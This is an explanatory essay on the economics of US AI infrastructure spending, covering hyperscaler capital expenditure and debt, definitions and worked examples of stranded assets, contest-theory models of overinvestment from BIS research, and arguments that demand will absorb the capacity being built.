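# Stranded AI infrastructure and what a fall in investment would mean for the race between AI labs

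## What is being built and when it counts as stranded

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centers, power plants and grid connections that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that US investment in it will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. A growing part of the money is borrowed, and the owners need years of rent or sales to recover what they spent. If those earnings don't come in, the infrastructure becomes a stranded asset, a term that came into use in the electricity industry. Economists, investors and AI companies disagree about how likely that is and how a large cut in spending would affect competition between the companies that develop the most capable models.

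### Who builds, owns, rents and pays

The largest builders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and Oracle, which are called hyperscalers because they operate very large clouds and data centers. Their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will reach $800.5 billion in 2026, against $707.1 billion of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. That would be the first year in the series in which capital expenditure exceeds operating cash flow. These figures appear in EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The total is a rough measure of AI spending because it includes projects unrelated to AI and leaves out data centers that the companies lease.

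Results from October 2026 show the same pattern. According to Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and their combined guidance for the full year was $720–740 billion. Their combined free cash flow (operating cash minus capital spending) was about $62 billion over the preceding twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. The total is still positive partly because it excludes Oracle and includes the last quarter of 2025, when spending was lower. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, noted that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year.

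Much of the demand for this capacity comes from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Alphabet and Meta develop models on their own machines, but OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on other companies for compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run a model. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft of the same paper, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public credit rating, and neither could support large-scale infrastructure borrowing alone. They instead sign agreements with hyperscalers, which give them access to chips and, in effect, the benefit of the hyperscalers' credit standing. Labs can also get compute from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, specialist companies that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out.

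Electric utilities supply most of the power. They build or contract for power plants and lines, and where regulators set electricity prices, utilities recover the cost from customers over decades. A utility may therefore commit money for forty years to serve a data center whose chips will be out of date in five or six years.

A data center's user, owner and funders are often different parties. A developer, an infrastructure fund or a real estate investment trust may own the building and lease it to a hyperscaler, which rents the computing to a lab, while banks and private credit funds (lenders outside the banking system) hold the debt. Outside investors own most of Meta's Hyperion campus, for example, and Meta will rent it. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers to need roughly $2.9 trillion for new computing capacity through 2028,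 with more than half coming from outside investors. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes the same shift from operating cash to debt.

Hyperscalers tend to buy chips with their own money, while outside lenders mostly finance buildings and power equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks debt often covers 70 to 80% of the cost of those longer-lived assets. Most of the chips, which have shorter lives, therefore belong to companies with other large businesses, and most of the project debt is for the buildings and power equipment. Neoclouds are an exception, because they borrow against their chips. Quartz (2026) reported a BIS warning about circular financing, in which a chipmaker or hyperscaler takes a stake in a lab that then commits to long-term purchases of chips or computing. Orders made under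 such a deal are weaker evidence of demand than orders a lab pays for out of sales.

### What the buildout costs

Van Nieuwerburgh bases the national total on one representative site, a 200-megawatt campus for training AI models. It costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. IT equipment accounts for $5.6 billion, the data center building for $2.2 billion, and additional power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections, for $0.4 billion. The campus holds roughly 1,170 racks, or cabinets, each with 72 of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Each rack draws about 142 kilowatts, while a rack of conventional processors often drew 5 to 10. Running continuously, the site would use as much electricity as 170,000 average US households.

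In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, about 183 gigawatts of a planned 509-gigawatt pipeline enter service between 2025 and 2032, and a further 118 gigawatts enter service later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 gigawatts would cost about $7.5 trillion. The model's total for the period is $10.3 trillion because it also includes early spending on projects that open after 2032 and assumes that the cost per megawatt rises by 4% a year. The 4% figure comes from a Brookings podcast, published in Chinese translation in 许's *史上最大投资潮*. The cost per megawatt rises even though computing gets cheaper, because Van Nieuwerburgh expects buyers to fill each megawatt with increasingly powerful and expensive equipment.

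The $10.3 trillion figure is a scenario that depends considerably on its assumptions. In March the same author estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP, by pricing 200 gigawatts at a constant $41 billion each. The comparison with earlier booms is also approximate. In the podcast Van Nieuwerburgh gave average shares of GDP of about 2.2% for railroads between 1870 and 1890 and 1.1% for telecommunications and fiber, but he cautioned that the historical series do not all measure the same things. Railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some years, and the railroad series leaves out locomotives and cars. The AI share is less sensitive to economic growth, and would still be about 3% if real growth reached 4% a year.

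### From stranded costs to stranded assets

For most of the twentieth century, a US electric utility held an exclusive territory and had to serve everyone in it. In return, regulators let it charge prices that recovered the cost of its plants. This arrangement broke down in the 1990s, when competition let new companies with cheap modern plants and no old debts undersell the utilities. As customers left, utilities lost the revenue they needed to pay for plants they had already built. Baumol and Sidak's *Stranded Costs* defines stranded costs as those that regulators had allowed utilities to recover through their rates, but that competition may have made harder or impossible to recover. The Congressional Budget Office's *Electric Utilities* (1998) treats them as utilities' potential losses under deregulation.

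Stranded assets were originally one class of these costs. An article in Public Utilities Fortnightly used the phrase for expensive power plants and excess capacity, and listed power-purchase contracts separately as stranded liabilities. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services pointed out that no one could calculate stranded costs before restructuring, because they depended on a market price for electricity that did not yet exist. In a state with low regulated prices, the plants might gain value, which would leave the utilities with "stranded benefits." The argument was largely about who should pay, and *Electricity's Stranded Costs* (1998) opens with that question.

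Writers on climate change later applied the term to coal, oil and gas. A coal plant can lose its expected earnings because a government restricts emissions or because its customers switch to cheaper power. In this broader sense, the term covered any asset that lost its value earlier than the owner had planned, whether or not a regulator had promised the owner anything.

Both senses apply to AI. A regulated utility that builds a gas plant for a data center stands roughly where utilities stood in the 1990s, with costs that it expects to pass on to customers. The owner of a warehouse of GPUs has only its contracts and the market. One definition serves for both: a stranded asset is an asset that loses its expected earnings before its cost has been recovered. The size of the loss is

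stranded amount = unrecovered cost − recoverable value

Unrecovered cost is the part of the purchase price that earnings have not yet paid back. Recoverable value is the most the owner can still get from the asset, either by selling it or by keeping it and collecting what it earns after running costs. Nothing is stranded if recoverable value is greater than unrecovered cost.

Under this definition, a data center can be stranded even while it is running and full of paying customers, if their payments will never cover its cost.

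### Chips, buildings and grid equipment

How much of the cost remains unrecovered at any time depends on how long each part lasts. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's figures for the third quarter of 2026, when about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% went to data centers, with lives of seven to 40 years. These are accounting lives, the periods over which Alphabet spreads the cost in its books.

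A GPU can lose its earning power before it wears out. It may still work well after five years, but by then newer chips do far more computation with the same electricity, so customers will pay less for an hour on the old one. Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans against AI hardware with aircraft leasing but finds the comparison imperfect, because chips have a shorter economic life and their value depends on how model design changes.

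Buildings age more slowly, though not always as slowly as lenders assume. A hall wired and cooled for 10-kilowatt racks cannot take 142-kilowatt racks without an expensive refit, and today's halls could need similar refits if power densities keep rising. A remote location also narrows the choice of a second tenant, because some uses of computing need to be near their users. Training campuses can be far from any city because training does not need fast responses, and developers choose such sites for their power.

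Substations and transmission lines last longest, commonly for decades. They remain useful across generations of chips as long as a customer connected to them wants the electricity.

### A worked example

The example below applies the formula to the 200-megawatt campus. The costs are Van Nieuwerburgh's. I assumed how long each asset lasts and that its cost is recovered evenly over that time.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Assumed life | Unrecovered after three years |
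|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | 5 years | $2.24 billion |
| Building | $2.2 billion | 25 years | $1.94 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | 40 years | $0.37 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | | $4.55 billion |

Suppose that after three years the tenant leaves and rents for computing have fallen. The owner still hasn't recovered about $4.5 billion of the cost. If the owner can get $2.1 billion by selling the chips and finding a new use for the site, about $2.4 billion is stranded. The timing and the $2.1 billion are illustrative, and a real owner might have negotiated higher rents in the early years and recovered more by then.

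The amount left unrecovered depends heavily on when demand falls. After one year, about $7.0 billion would be unrecovered, most of it in IT equipment. After five years, $2.1 billion would be unrecovered, all of it in the building and the power infrastructure, and the owner would have to decide separately whether to buy new chips. A fall in demand soon after a burst of building, such as the rough doubling of hyperscalers' spending between 2025 and 2026, therefore strands much more than the same fall a few years later. The assumed life of the chips matters nearly as much. If they are assumed to last six years, as Alphabet assumes, instead of five, about $5.1 billion would be unrecovered after three years and $3.0 billion stranded.

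### What an hour of computing costs

AI computing is usually priced per GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. A second illustrative calculation splits the owner's cost of providing that hour into money already spent and money still to be spent.

Van Nieuwerburgh prices a rack of 72 GPUs at $4 million, or about $55,600 per GPU. If a GPU runs for all 43,800 hours in five years, it has to earn about $1.27 per hour to cover its capital cost.

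The rack draws 142 kilowatts, and for every kilowatt that goes to computing, the site uses another 0.2 kilowatts, mostly for cooling. Each GPU's share of the total is about 2.4 kilowatts, which costs about $0.17 an hour at an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

So the owner needs roughly $1.44 an hour per GPU to recover the cost of the rack and pay for power. The full requirement is higher because this leaves out staff, repairs, other IT equipment, the building and any return on the money. The building adds only about 12 cents if its cost is spread over 25 years. Requiring a 10% annual return on the $4 million adds more, raising the capital charge from $1.27 to about $1.67. Idle time matters even more, since a GPU that is busy half the time has to earn $2.54 in each hour it works to recover the hardware cost alone.

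Once the owner has bought the rack, though, the $1.27 is spent whether or not the rack runs. If the market price drops to 60 cents, each hour of work still brings in 43 cents more than the electricity costs. The owner does better to keep the rack running, even though that repays only about a third of the capital charge. On these assumptions, at market prices between roughly 17 cents and $1.44, the rack is worth running but will not earn back its purchase price. Other running costs raise the lower figure somewhat. A collapse in the price of computing would ruin some owners, but most of their chips would stay in use, perhaps under new owners.

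### Slower growth, a plateau and a reversal

Reports of an AI slowdown can refer to slower growth in investment, a plateau, or a reversal. Hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is $800 billion. If they spent $1 trillion in 2027, growth would slow from about 100% to 25%, even though more money than ever would go into construction. If they spent $800 billion again in each of the next few years, investment would plateau. An investment reversal is a sustained fall in yearly spending, say to $500 billion in 2027 with no recovery in 2028.

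Spending is already expected to grow more slowly. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will likely spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than their guidance for 2026. A single cut in planned spending is also poor evidence of a reversal. In October, Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The drop in borrowing is more worrying. AI debt issuance worldwide fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but a few months of scarce credit are not yet a sustained fall in spending. Existing contracts would also slow any fall. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

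Even a plateau would add a lot of compute. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $800 billion a year would pay for nearly 20 gigawatts annually if all of it went into AI campuses. The US had about 50 gigawatts of data centers of every kind in early 2026. In a plateau or a mild reversal, the installed total would keep rising until owners retired as many chips each year as they bought. A plateau would affect the companies that sell chips and construction much sooner, because their expansion plans depend on growing orders.

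Stranding and reversal can also occur separately. A new generation of chips can strand the old one during a boom. Spending can also fall because developers cannot get power or chips. Van Nieuwerburgh observes that existing facilities may then become more valuable for lack of new competitors.

A fall in investment would matter beyond the owners and lenders because of race dynamics, in which rivalry leads labs to favor speed over safety work or caution. A lab that would like another two months to test a model may release it now because it expects a competitor to release first if it waits. Labs need compute to train their models and to serve them to customers, and they now compete for it with investors' money. A fall in investment would reduce the number of chips added each year, but the chips already installed would remain, and most would still be cheap enough to run.

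## The view that competition has produced too much capacity

Some economists think that AI companies would build too much even if the technology worked as well as the companies hope. Each company bases its spending on its own expected sales, but some of those sales would be taken from competitors and add nothing to the industry's total. When every company does this, their combined spending can exceed what the market will repay. A company can't avoid the problem by spending cautiously, because it may then lose its customers to the others. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* describes investors who know they may have picked the wrong model but believe that spending slowly is no better than not spending.

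### A simple contest

The standard model of this kind of rivalry is a contest in which n identical firms compete for a prize worth V by spending money that none of them gets back. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

If one firm spends x and the others together spend Y, the first firm's expected profit is

profit = V × x / (x + Y) − x

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings. A small increase in x raises expected winnings at the rate V × Y / (x + Y)², so the firm stops where

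V × Y / (x + Y)² = 1

Identical firms end up spending the same amount. The others' spending Y is then (n − 1)x, and total spending is nx. Substituting these gives

V × (n − 1)x / (n²x²) = 1

which simplifies to

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives the total for all firms, (n − 1)V / n. For a prize of 100, the results are:

| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
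|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of firms grows, each spends less, but total spending approaches the value of the prize. Each firm expects a profit when it decides to spend, so none has made a mistake. With five firms competing for a prize of 100, each spends 16, and the four that don't win lose all of it.

The firms would each earn more if they all spent less. Suppose two firms agree to spend 5 each instead of 25. Each still has an even chance of winning, and its expected profit rises from 25 to 45. But if one firm breaks the agreement and spends 17 while the other still spends 5, it wins 77% of the time and its expected profit rises to about 60. *Racing to Ruin*, an economics paper that models speed and safety, finds a similar problem. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as preferring a joint slowdown but finding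 an enforceable agreement very hard to reach.

### The BIS model of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper published in July, applies contest theory to AI. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions in a "winner-take-most" market, where the leaders collect most of the revenue. The model also includes the timing of investment, debt and the financial ties between firms.

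Firms commit capital before they know how productive AI will be. A firm that waited a year would know more about demand, but a competitor that had already committed would have a head start. Committing early makes a bust more likely because more capital is already at risk when disappointing news arrives.

Debt and circular financing let firms commit more than their own cash would allow. If revenue falls short, a borrower that cannot repay its lenders may have to sell its hardware. The most likely buyers of specialized AI hardware are other AI companies, which may be short of money at the same time. The seller then gets less than the hardware could earn in use. *The AI investment race* cites a 1992 article in which Shleifer and Vishny made this argument about specialized assets.

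Losses from forced sales grow with debt. Suppose a company owns chips worth $100 billion, and its lenders don't allow the ratio of debt to chip value to rise above its starting level. If the price of chips then falls by 10%, the company would have to sell about $4 billion of chips to repay debt if it had borrowed $30 billion, and $15 billion if it had borrowed $60 billion. When many companies sell at once, the price falls further and forces another round of sales.

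Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numerical values using data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which *The AI investment race* calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the socially efficient amount, the level at which another dollar of investment would bring society just one dollar of benefit. The ratio rises to about 3 when demand is less elastic.

Elasticity is how much sales respond to price. If a 10% price cut raises computing purchases by 20%, total revenue grows, and revenue from new uses covers part of the cost of new capacity. If the same cut raises purchases by only 5%, total revenue falls, and a firm that adds capacity then gets its extra revenue from its competitors, as in the simple contest.

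A ratio of 1.5 means that a third of investment is excess, and a ratio of 3 means that two-thirds is. If these ratios applied to the roughly $800 billion that hyperscalers are spending in 2026, the efficient amount would be about $530 billion at a ratio of 1.5 and $270 billion at a ratio of 3. Even $270 billion is nearly three times what these companies spent in 2020, so the model is compatible with a very large buildout. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul calling potential demand for AI services "clearly vast." The ratios don't measure how many data centers stand empty. A change in the assumed elasticity is enough to double the estimate, so at present the ratios are better evidence that competition leads to excess investment than of how large the excess is.

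Rungcharoenkitkul also found that one firm's failure can spread to others through chains of financial exposure, especially in a more concentrated network. If a lab in a circular deal fails, for example, the hyperscaler that invested in it loses both the value of its stake and the expected sales at once, and may then cut orders from its own suppliers.

### Why larger booms end in deeper busts

The firms in the model pay for capacity first and learn later how much revenue AI will bring. A larger commitment therefore leaves them with more to recover if the revenue is low. Suppose AI brings the industry $5 trillion if it delivers and $2.5 trillion if it disappoints, however much the firms have built. Before any interest or losses from forced sales, the industry's surplus would be:

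| Capital committed | Surplus if AI delivers | Surplus if AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $3 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |
| $4 trillion | $1 trillion | −$1.5 trillion |

An industry that had committed $2 trillion could survive losing half its revenue, but one that had committed $4 trillion would lose $1.5 trillion. Forced sales would add to that loss if the industry had borrowed much of the money.

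The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* contains a fuller version of this calculation, based on Rungcharoenkitkul's model. It covers cumulative AI commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. The sector's surplus shrinks as commitments rise, and it can turn negative if productivity is half what firms expected and some of the financing unwinds. Hyperscalers could approach the top of that range without any further growth in spending. Spending $400 billion in 2025 and $800 billion in each of the next five years would total $4.4 trillion, though some of that is for projects unrelated to AI.

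Excess capacity also delays the next round of orders, so a larger boom can lead to a longer fall in investment. Suppose customers will pay for 100 units of computing, and owners retire a fifth of the original stock each year. If the industry has built 150 units, it can go about 20 months before it needs replacements. If it has built 300, it can go 40 months. Chip orders could stay very low throughout, even while much of the equipment is in use.

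### The warning in the BIS annual report

The annual report has more institutional weight than the working paper, which gives its author's views and not necessarily those of the bank. But the two are not independent evidence of overbuilding, because the report uses the same model to estimate the sector's surplus.

The BIS thinks the hyperscalers may be doing some of their spending because they believe only a few companies will dominate. If returns disappoint, lenders and investors could withdraw suddenly and turn the boom into a long bust. The companies that design and build data centers would be exposed too, because their finances are weaker than those of the hyperscalers that hire them. The BIS also compares AI with canals, railways and the dotcom boom, in which a real technological advance attracted more capital than it could repay.

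AI companies are still short of chips and electricity, but the BIS argues that such shortages may themselves add to over-investment. A company that fears it won't get enough computing in 2028 signs a long contract now, and its competitors do the same. Once the shortage ends, these companies still have to pay, whether or not their customers need the capacity. Current shortages are therefore good evidence of demand today but much weaker evidence that demand will match everything companies have ordered.

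In January, the BIS paper *Financing the AI boom* described the risks to the economy and financial stability as apparently moderate. By June the bank's general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, was warning that competition for market share might already have caused over-investment, according to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026). Another BIS official, Zhang Tao, expected that a correction could unwind much faster than past banking crises, according to Lichtenberg's *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (2026). But in September Hernández de Cos called the promise of AI "real", according to Reuters' *AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says* (2026).

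### A prize that can grow or shrink

In the simple contest, the prize stays the same however much firms spend. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, since more computing can produce better models and make new services affordable.

A larger prize does not reduce the waste by itself. If the prize, V, doubles, firms double their spending, and five firms together still spend 80% of V. The waste falls only if spending enlarges the prize, so that some of a firm's extra revenue comes from new uses of AI instead of from its competitors. Rungcharoenkitkul's model allows for this through the elasticity of demand and still produces over-investment, though it would produce less if demand were more elastic than the baseline assumes.

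Estimates of AI's effect on productivity give a rough idea of the possible economic gain. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports a median estimate of about half a percentage point a year of additional growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. After eight years, output would be about 4% higher than otherwise, and AI companies would collect only part of that gain as revenue. Van Nieuwerburgh expects US investment to average 3.6% of GDP a year over the same eight years. On these figures, the investment would be slow to pay for itself, although the gain could continue for much longer than eight years. The economy-wide estimates in the BIS annual report date from 2024 and 2025, before the most capable current models, and may well be too low.

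AI could also shrink the market it depends on for revenue. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment and leave a smaller consumer market. Workers who lose their wages buy less, which gives firms less reason to automate further. In one scenario of a simulation in the BIS annual report, output growth rises at first, but weak consumer demand eventually pushes it below its historical rate of 2% a year. In another, growth keeps accelerating. Companies are investing without knowing which of these very different markets they will be selling to.

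### How many firms can win

Firms can overbuild even when several of them share the market. In the simple contest, x / (x + Y) can be a firm's share of the market's revenue instead of its chance of taking everything, and the algebra stays the same. Overbuilding then depends on how strongly extra spending moves market share.

Economists often represent this with an exponent, r. A firm's share is then x^r divided by the sum of x^r for all firms, and total spending is r(n − 1)V / n. With five firms and a prize of 100, the firms spend 80 in total when r is 1 and the entire prize when r is 1.25. They spend only 40 when r is 0.5, because a firm then gains fewer customers by outspending its competitors. The argument that firms have overbuilt is therefore strongest if a small lead in AI brings a large share of customers.

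Cheap substitutes suggest a low r. *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper on Indian AI policy, points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now perform nearly as well as the leading models and cost a fraction as much to train. But Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think that companies that build a model into their software will find it expensive to switch, and that incumbents will probably keep their position even if better alternatives appear. Economies of scale could also help incumbents keep their position. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) compares training AI models to an arms race in education and argues that scale and network effects push firms to over-invest to stay ahead.

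The answer may also differ along the supply chain. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, divides the chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. A hyperscaler whose own model fails can rent its machines to a more successful lab, so it would lose less than a losing firm in the simple contest, which gets nothing back. But if the industry as a whole has built too much, another owner will have no one to rent to.

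Companies also invest based on what they expect the market to become, and they could be wrong. If they spend as though a few winners will earn high profits, but the market ends up with many similar suppliers, competition will push prices down and profits will be lower than any of them planned for. Evidence that AI is not a winner-take-most market is therefore only partly reassuring for their lenders.

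### What users gain

Unlike money spent in the simple contest, which only changes who wins, money spent on data centers also produces useful work, and competition can make that work cheaper. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) attributes the fall in the price of frontier-grade AI during 2025 to close competition between the US and China.

The sector surplus in the BIS annual report is revenue minus capital expenditure and debt payments, so it leaves out most of this benefit. If a customer would have paid $100 for a service but gets it for $20, only the $20 counts. A negative surplus is a loss for companies and their lenders, but society could still benefit overall. The working paper's ratio of 1.5 is a stronger claim because it compares investment with the socially efficient level.

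Competition can help users and still be wasteful if each new firm has to repeat the same expensive work. Mankiw and Whinston's *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), which Rungcharoenkitkul also cites, explains how. Suppose a unit of computing costs 20 to supply, the market price is 120 minus the number of units sold, and each firm chooses its output taking the others' output as given. Four firms would sell 80 units in total at a price of 40. A fifth firm would raise total sales to about 83 units and lower the price to about 37.

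The fifth firm earns about 278 before the cost of developing its model. But it takes most of its sales from the other four firms, and the combined gain to customers and all five firms is about 61. If the model costs 200 to develop, entering earns the firm a profit of about 78 and leaves society 139 worse off. If development costs 50, both the firm and society gain.

The argument about waste is therefore stronger for computing that several labs use to train similar models than for computing that serves customers. Even duplicate training has some value, because one lab may discover something the others miss. Many chips can also do either job, so the split between the two uses can change.

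Owners cannot repay their loans with gains that go to users. But if competition pushed the price of a GPU-hour down to 60 cents, as in the earlier example, the 84 cents that the owner failed to recover would be a saving for the customer, not a loss to society.

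## The view that demand will use what is built

Spare capacity does less harm when demand is growing fast. Suppose an industry has built twice the computing its customers want and then stops building. If demand grows fivefold a year, customers will need all of it within about five months. If demand grows by 30% a year, that will take about two years and eight months, and chips that last five years will be more than halfway through their lives. A shortage can take longer to fix, because a company that runs out of computing may wait years for a transformer or a grid connection while its customers go elsewhere. Whether a shortage is more dangerous than a glut therefore depends mostly on how long AI demand can keep growing at its recent pace.

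### Revenue, orders and rents in 2026

Revenue at the leading labs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued, it would reach an annual rate of roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI. The same growth rate implies about $200 billion at the end of 2026.

Part of this money goes to the owners of chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Labs also pay for compute with investors' money, so their spending partly reflects sales they hope to make. Nvidia's sales are an even less direct measure of final demand, because hyperscalers are among its main customers. Wang and Chen put Nvidia's data-center revenue at $75.2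 billion in one quarter in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), but they also think capital expenditure has grown faster than revenue in some parts of the industry.

Orders for future capacity are large. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, collects them from company filings. Amazon has commitments from OpenAI for 2 gigawatts and from Anthropic for 5 gigawatts of computing on its Trainium chips, starting to ramp up in 2027. Oracle raised its revenue guidance for the 2027 fiscal year to $90 billion, from $67 billion the year before. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, though these are payments Microsoft has promised to landlords rather than orders from customers. Much of the backlog also depends on the same few labs.

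Rental prices suggest a tight market. In a prospectus filed in May 2026, SpaceX, which owns large AI data centers, valued computing at a neocloud rate of $3.33 per GPU-hour. The owner in the earlier example needed about $1.44 per GPU-hour to recover the cost of the rack and pay for power. At $3.33, a GPU running continuously would earn back its share of the rack's cost in about two years. However, SpaceX has computing to sell, which gives it a reason to favor a high rate, and one rate cannot represent chips of different ages.

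Cloud companies rarely publish utilization, the share of time their chips are busy, so outsiders must infer it. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Lab revenue grew at about the same pace or slightly faster, so revenue per unit of capacity seems to have held up, whereas in a glut it would have fallen. The comparison is rough because the capacity figure covers many owners, while the revenue figure covers only the leading labs.

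### Power plants and their other customers

A surplus of data centers need not leave a surplus of power plants. McKinsey's *Powering AI*, published in 2026, contrasts electricity with the fiber-optic cable that telecommunications companies overbuilt in the early 2000s. The cable could only carry data, but a power plant can also sell to factories, offices and homes. Many old plants are due to close as well. McKinsey expects 50 to 75 gigawatts of coal and other aging capacity to retire by 2030, while demand grows by about 120 gigawatts. Existing plants have about 40 gigawatts to spare, and companies have committed to build about 100 more. The national shortfall is then

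120 + (50 to 75) − 40 − 100 = 30 to 55 gigawatts

The result depends heavily on the forecast for data centers, which account for most of the growth. If demand grew by 90 gigawatts instead of 120, the shortfall in the low estimate would disappear. At 65 gigawatts, the shortfall in the high estimate would disappear too. Utilities could still use new plants to replace old ones, but an owner who had counted on a data center's payments might have to sell the power for less and never recover the plant's full cost.

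On-site generation is more at risk of being stranded, because a gas turbine beside a remote campus has no other customer unless someone connects it to the grid. Nearly 60% of respondents to a McKinsey survey of industry leaders expect to have permanent on-site generation by 2030. The argument is also weak for chips, which have few uses outside computing.

People who warn of overbuilding often cite the long queue of data center requests for grid connections. McKinsey estimates that this queue is nine times its forecast of new demand by 2030, but many requests are duplicates, because developers apply in several places to see which offers power first. But contracted and high-confidence projects alone total twice the forecast, and duplicate applications explain that excess less convincingly.

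Physical delays may remove some of that excess. *Data center power* (McDonald, 2026), written for the asset manager Janus Henderson, tracked 259 US projects with a combined 157.4 gigawatts of announced capacity. McDonald concluded that 84.7 gigawatts, or 54%, would be running by 2030, based on signed connection agreements, verified on-site power and signs of progress such as site work or equipment orders. The main obstacles are transformers, fuel and water supplies, and skilled labor. McDonald expects deliveries to peak at about 25 gigawatts in 2027 and then drop to between 13 and 15 gigawatts a year.

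Some of the missing capacity is delayed rather than canceled. McDonald gets a total of 112.1 gigawatts by weighting each project by its probability of eventually being completed, so about 27 gigawatts would arrive after 2030, when demand may be quite different. Delays can also strand equipment. If the owner of the 200-megawatt campus installed its chips and then waited a year for a transformer, the chips would lose a fifth of their assumed life, worth about $1.1 billion.

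Both firms have a commercial interest in the buildout. McKinsey sells advice to utilities, developers and their investors, and its article points them to opportunities. Janus Henderson manages investors' money, and McDonald names suppliers of memory, cooling systems and transformers as likely beneficiaries. Readers can check McKinsey's calculation from the inputs it gives, but McDonald's article gives totals without listing the projects behind them. Even if both are right about supply, customers have to pay for it. At $41 billion per gigawatt, McDonald's 84.7 gigawatts would cost about $3.5 trillion.

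### What companies must expect to spend this much

Wachter and Wachter treat the spending as information about demand. They assume that companies invest until one more dollar only just pays for itself. Under that assumption, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity, so they can infer from the size of the buildout how large a rise in productivity would justify it.

The five hyperscalers invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and they were only replacing it, they owned about $620 billion of it. Suppose productivity then rises by a factor m, so that they want m times as much. Over the four years from 2024 to 2027 they replace a quarter of the old stock once, add the extra capital, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

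total investment = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m]

Actual and forecast spending for those years totals $2,452 billion, which makes m about 2.7. Of that total, $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027, because no company had issued formal guidance for that year.

A single boom of this size would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also assume a 50% chance of another equal boom in 2029 and again in 2030. With one more boom, the gain is about 20%, and with both it is 58%. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth*, Jessica Wachter called the case with no further boom "pretty pessimistic" and compared its annual effect to that of the information technology boom of the 1990s.

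Yearly investment falls steeply in that case even though companies have judged demand correctly, because once they have the capital they want, they only replace what wears out. In the model, replacement costs about $441 billion a year after 2030, about 60% less than estimated investment in 2027.

Wachter and Wachter say their method identifies the boom managers believe in and does not prove that it has happened. The companies that laid too much fiber in the late 1990s also expected customers to pay for it. Rivalry could raise spending too. If a third of AI investment were excess, as in the BIS baseline, the same formula would give a productivity factor of about 1.9, or only 1.2 if two-thirds were excess. The estimate could also be too low, since cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would invest less than their productivity justified. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* accepts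 the method as a good measure of companies' beliefs but notes how much it assumes about market power and the chance of further booms.

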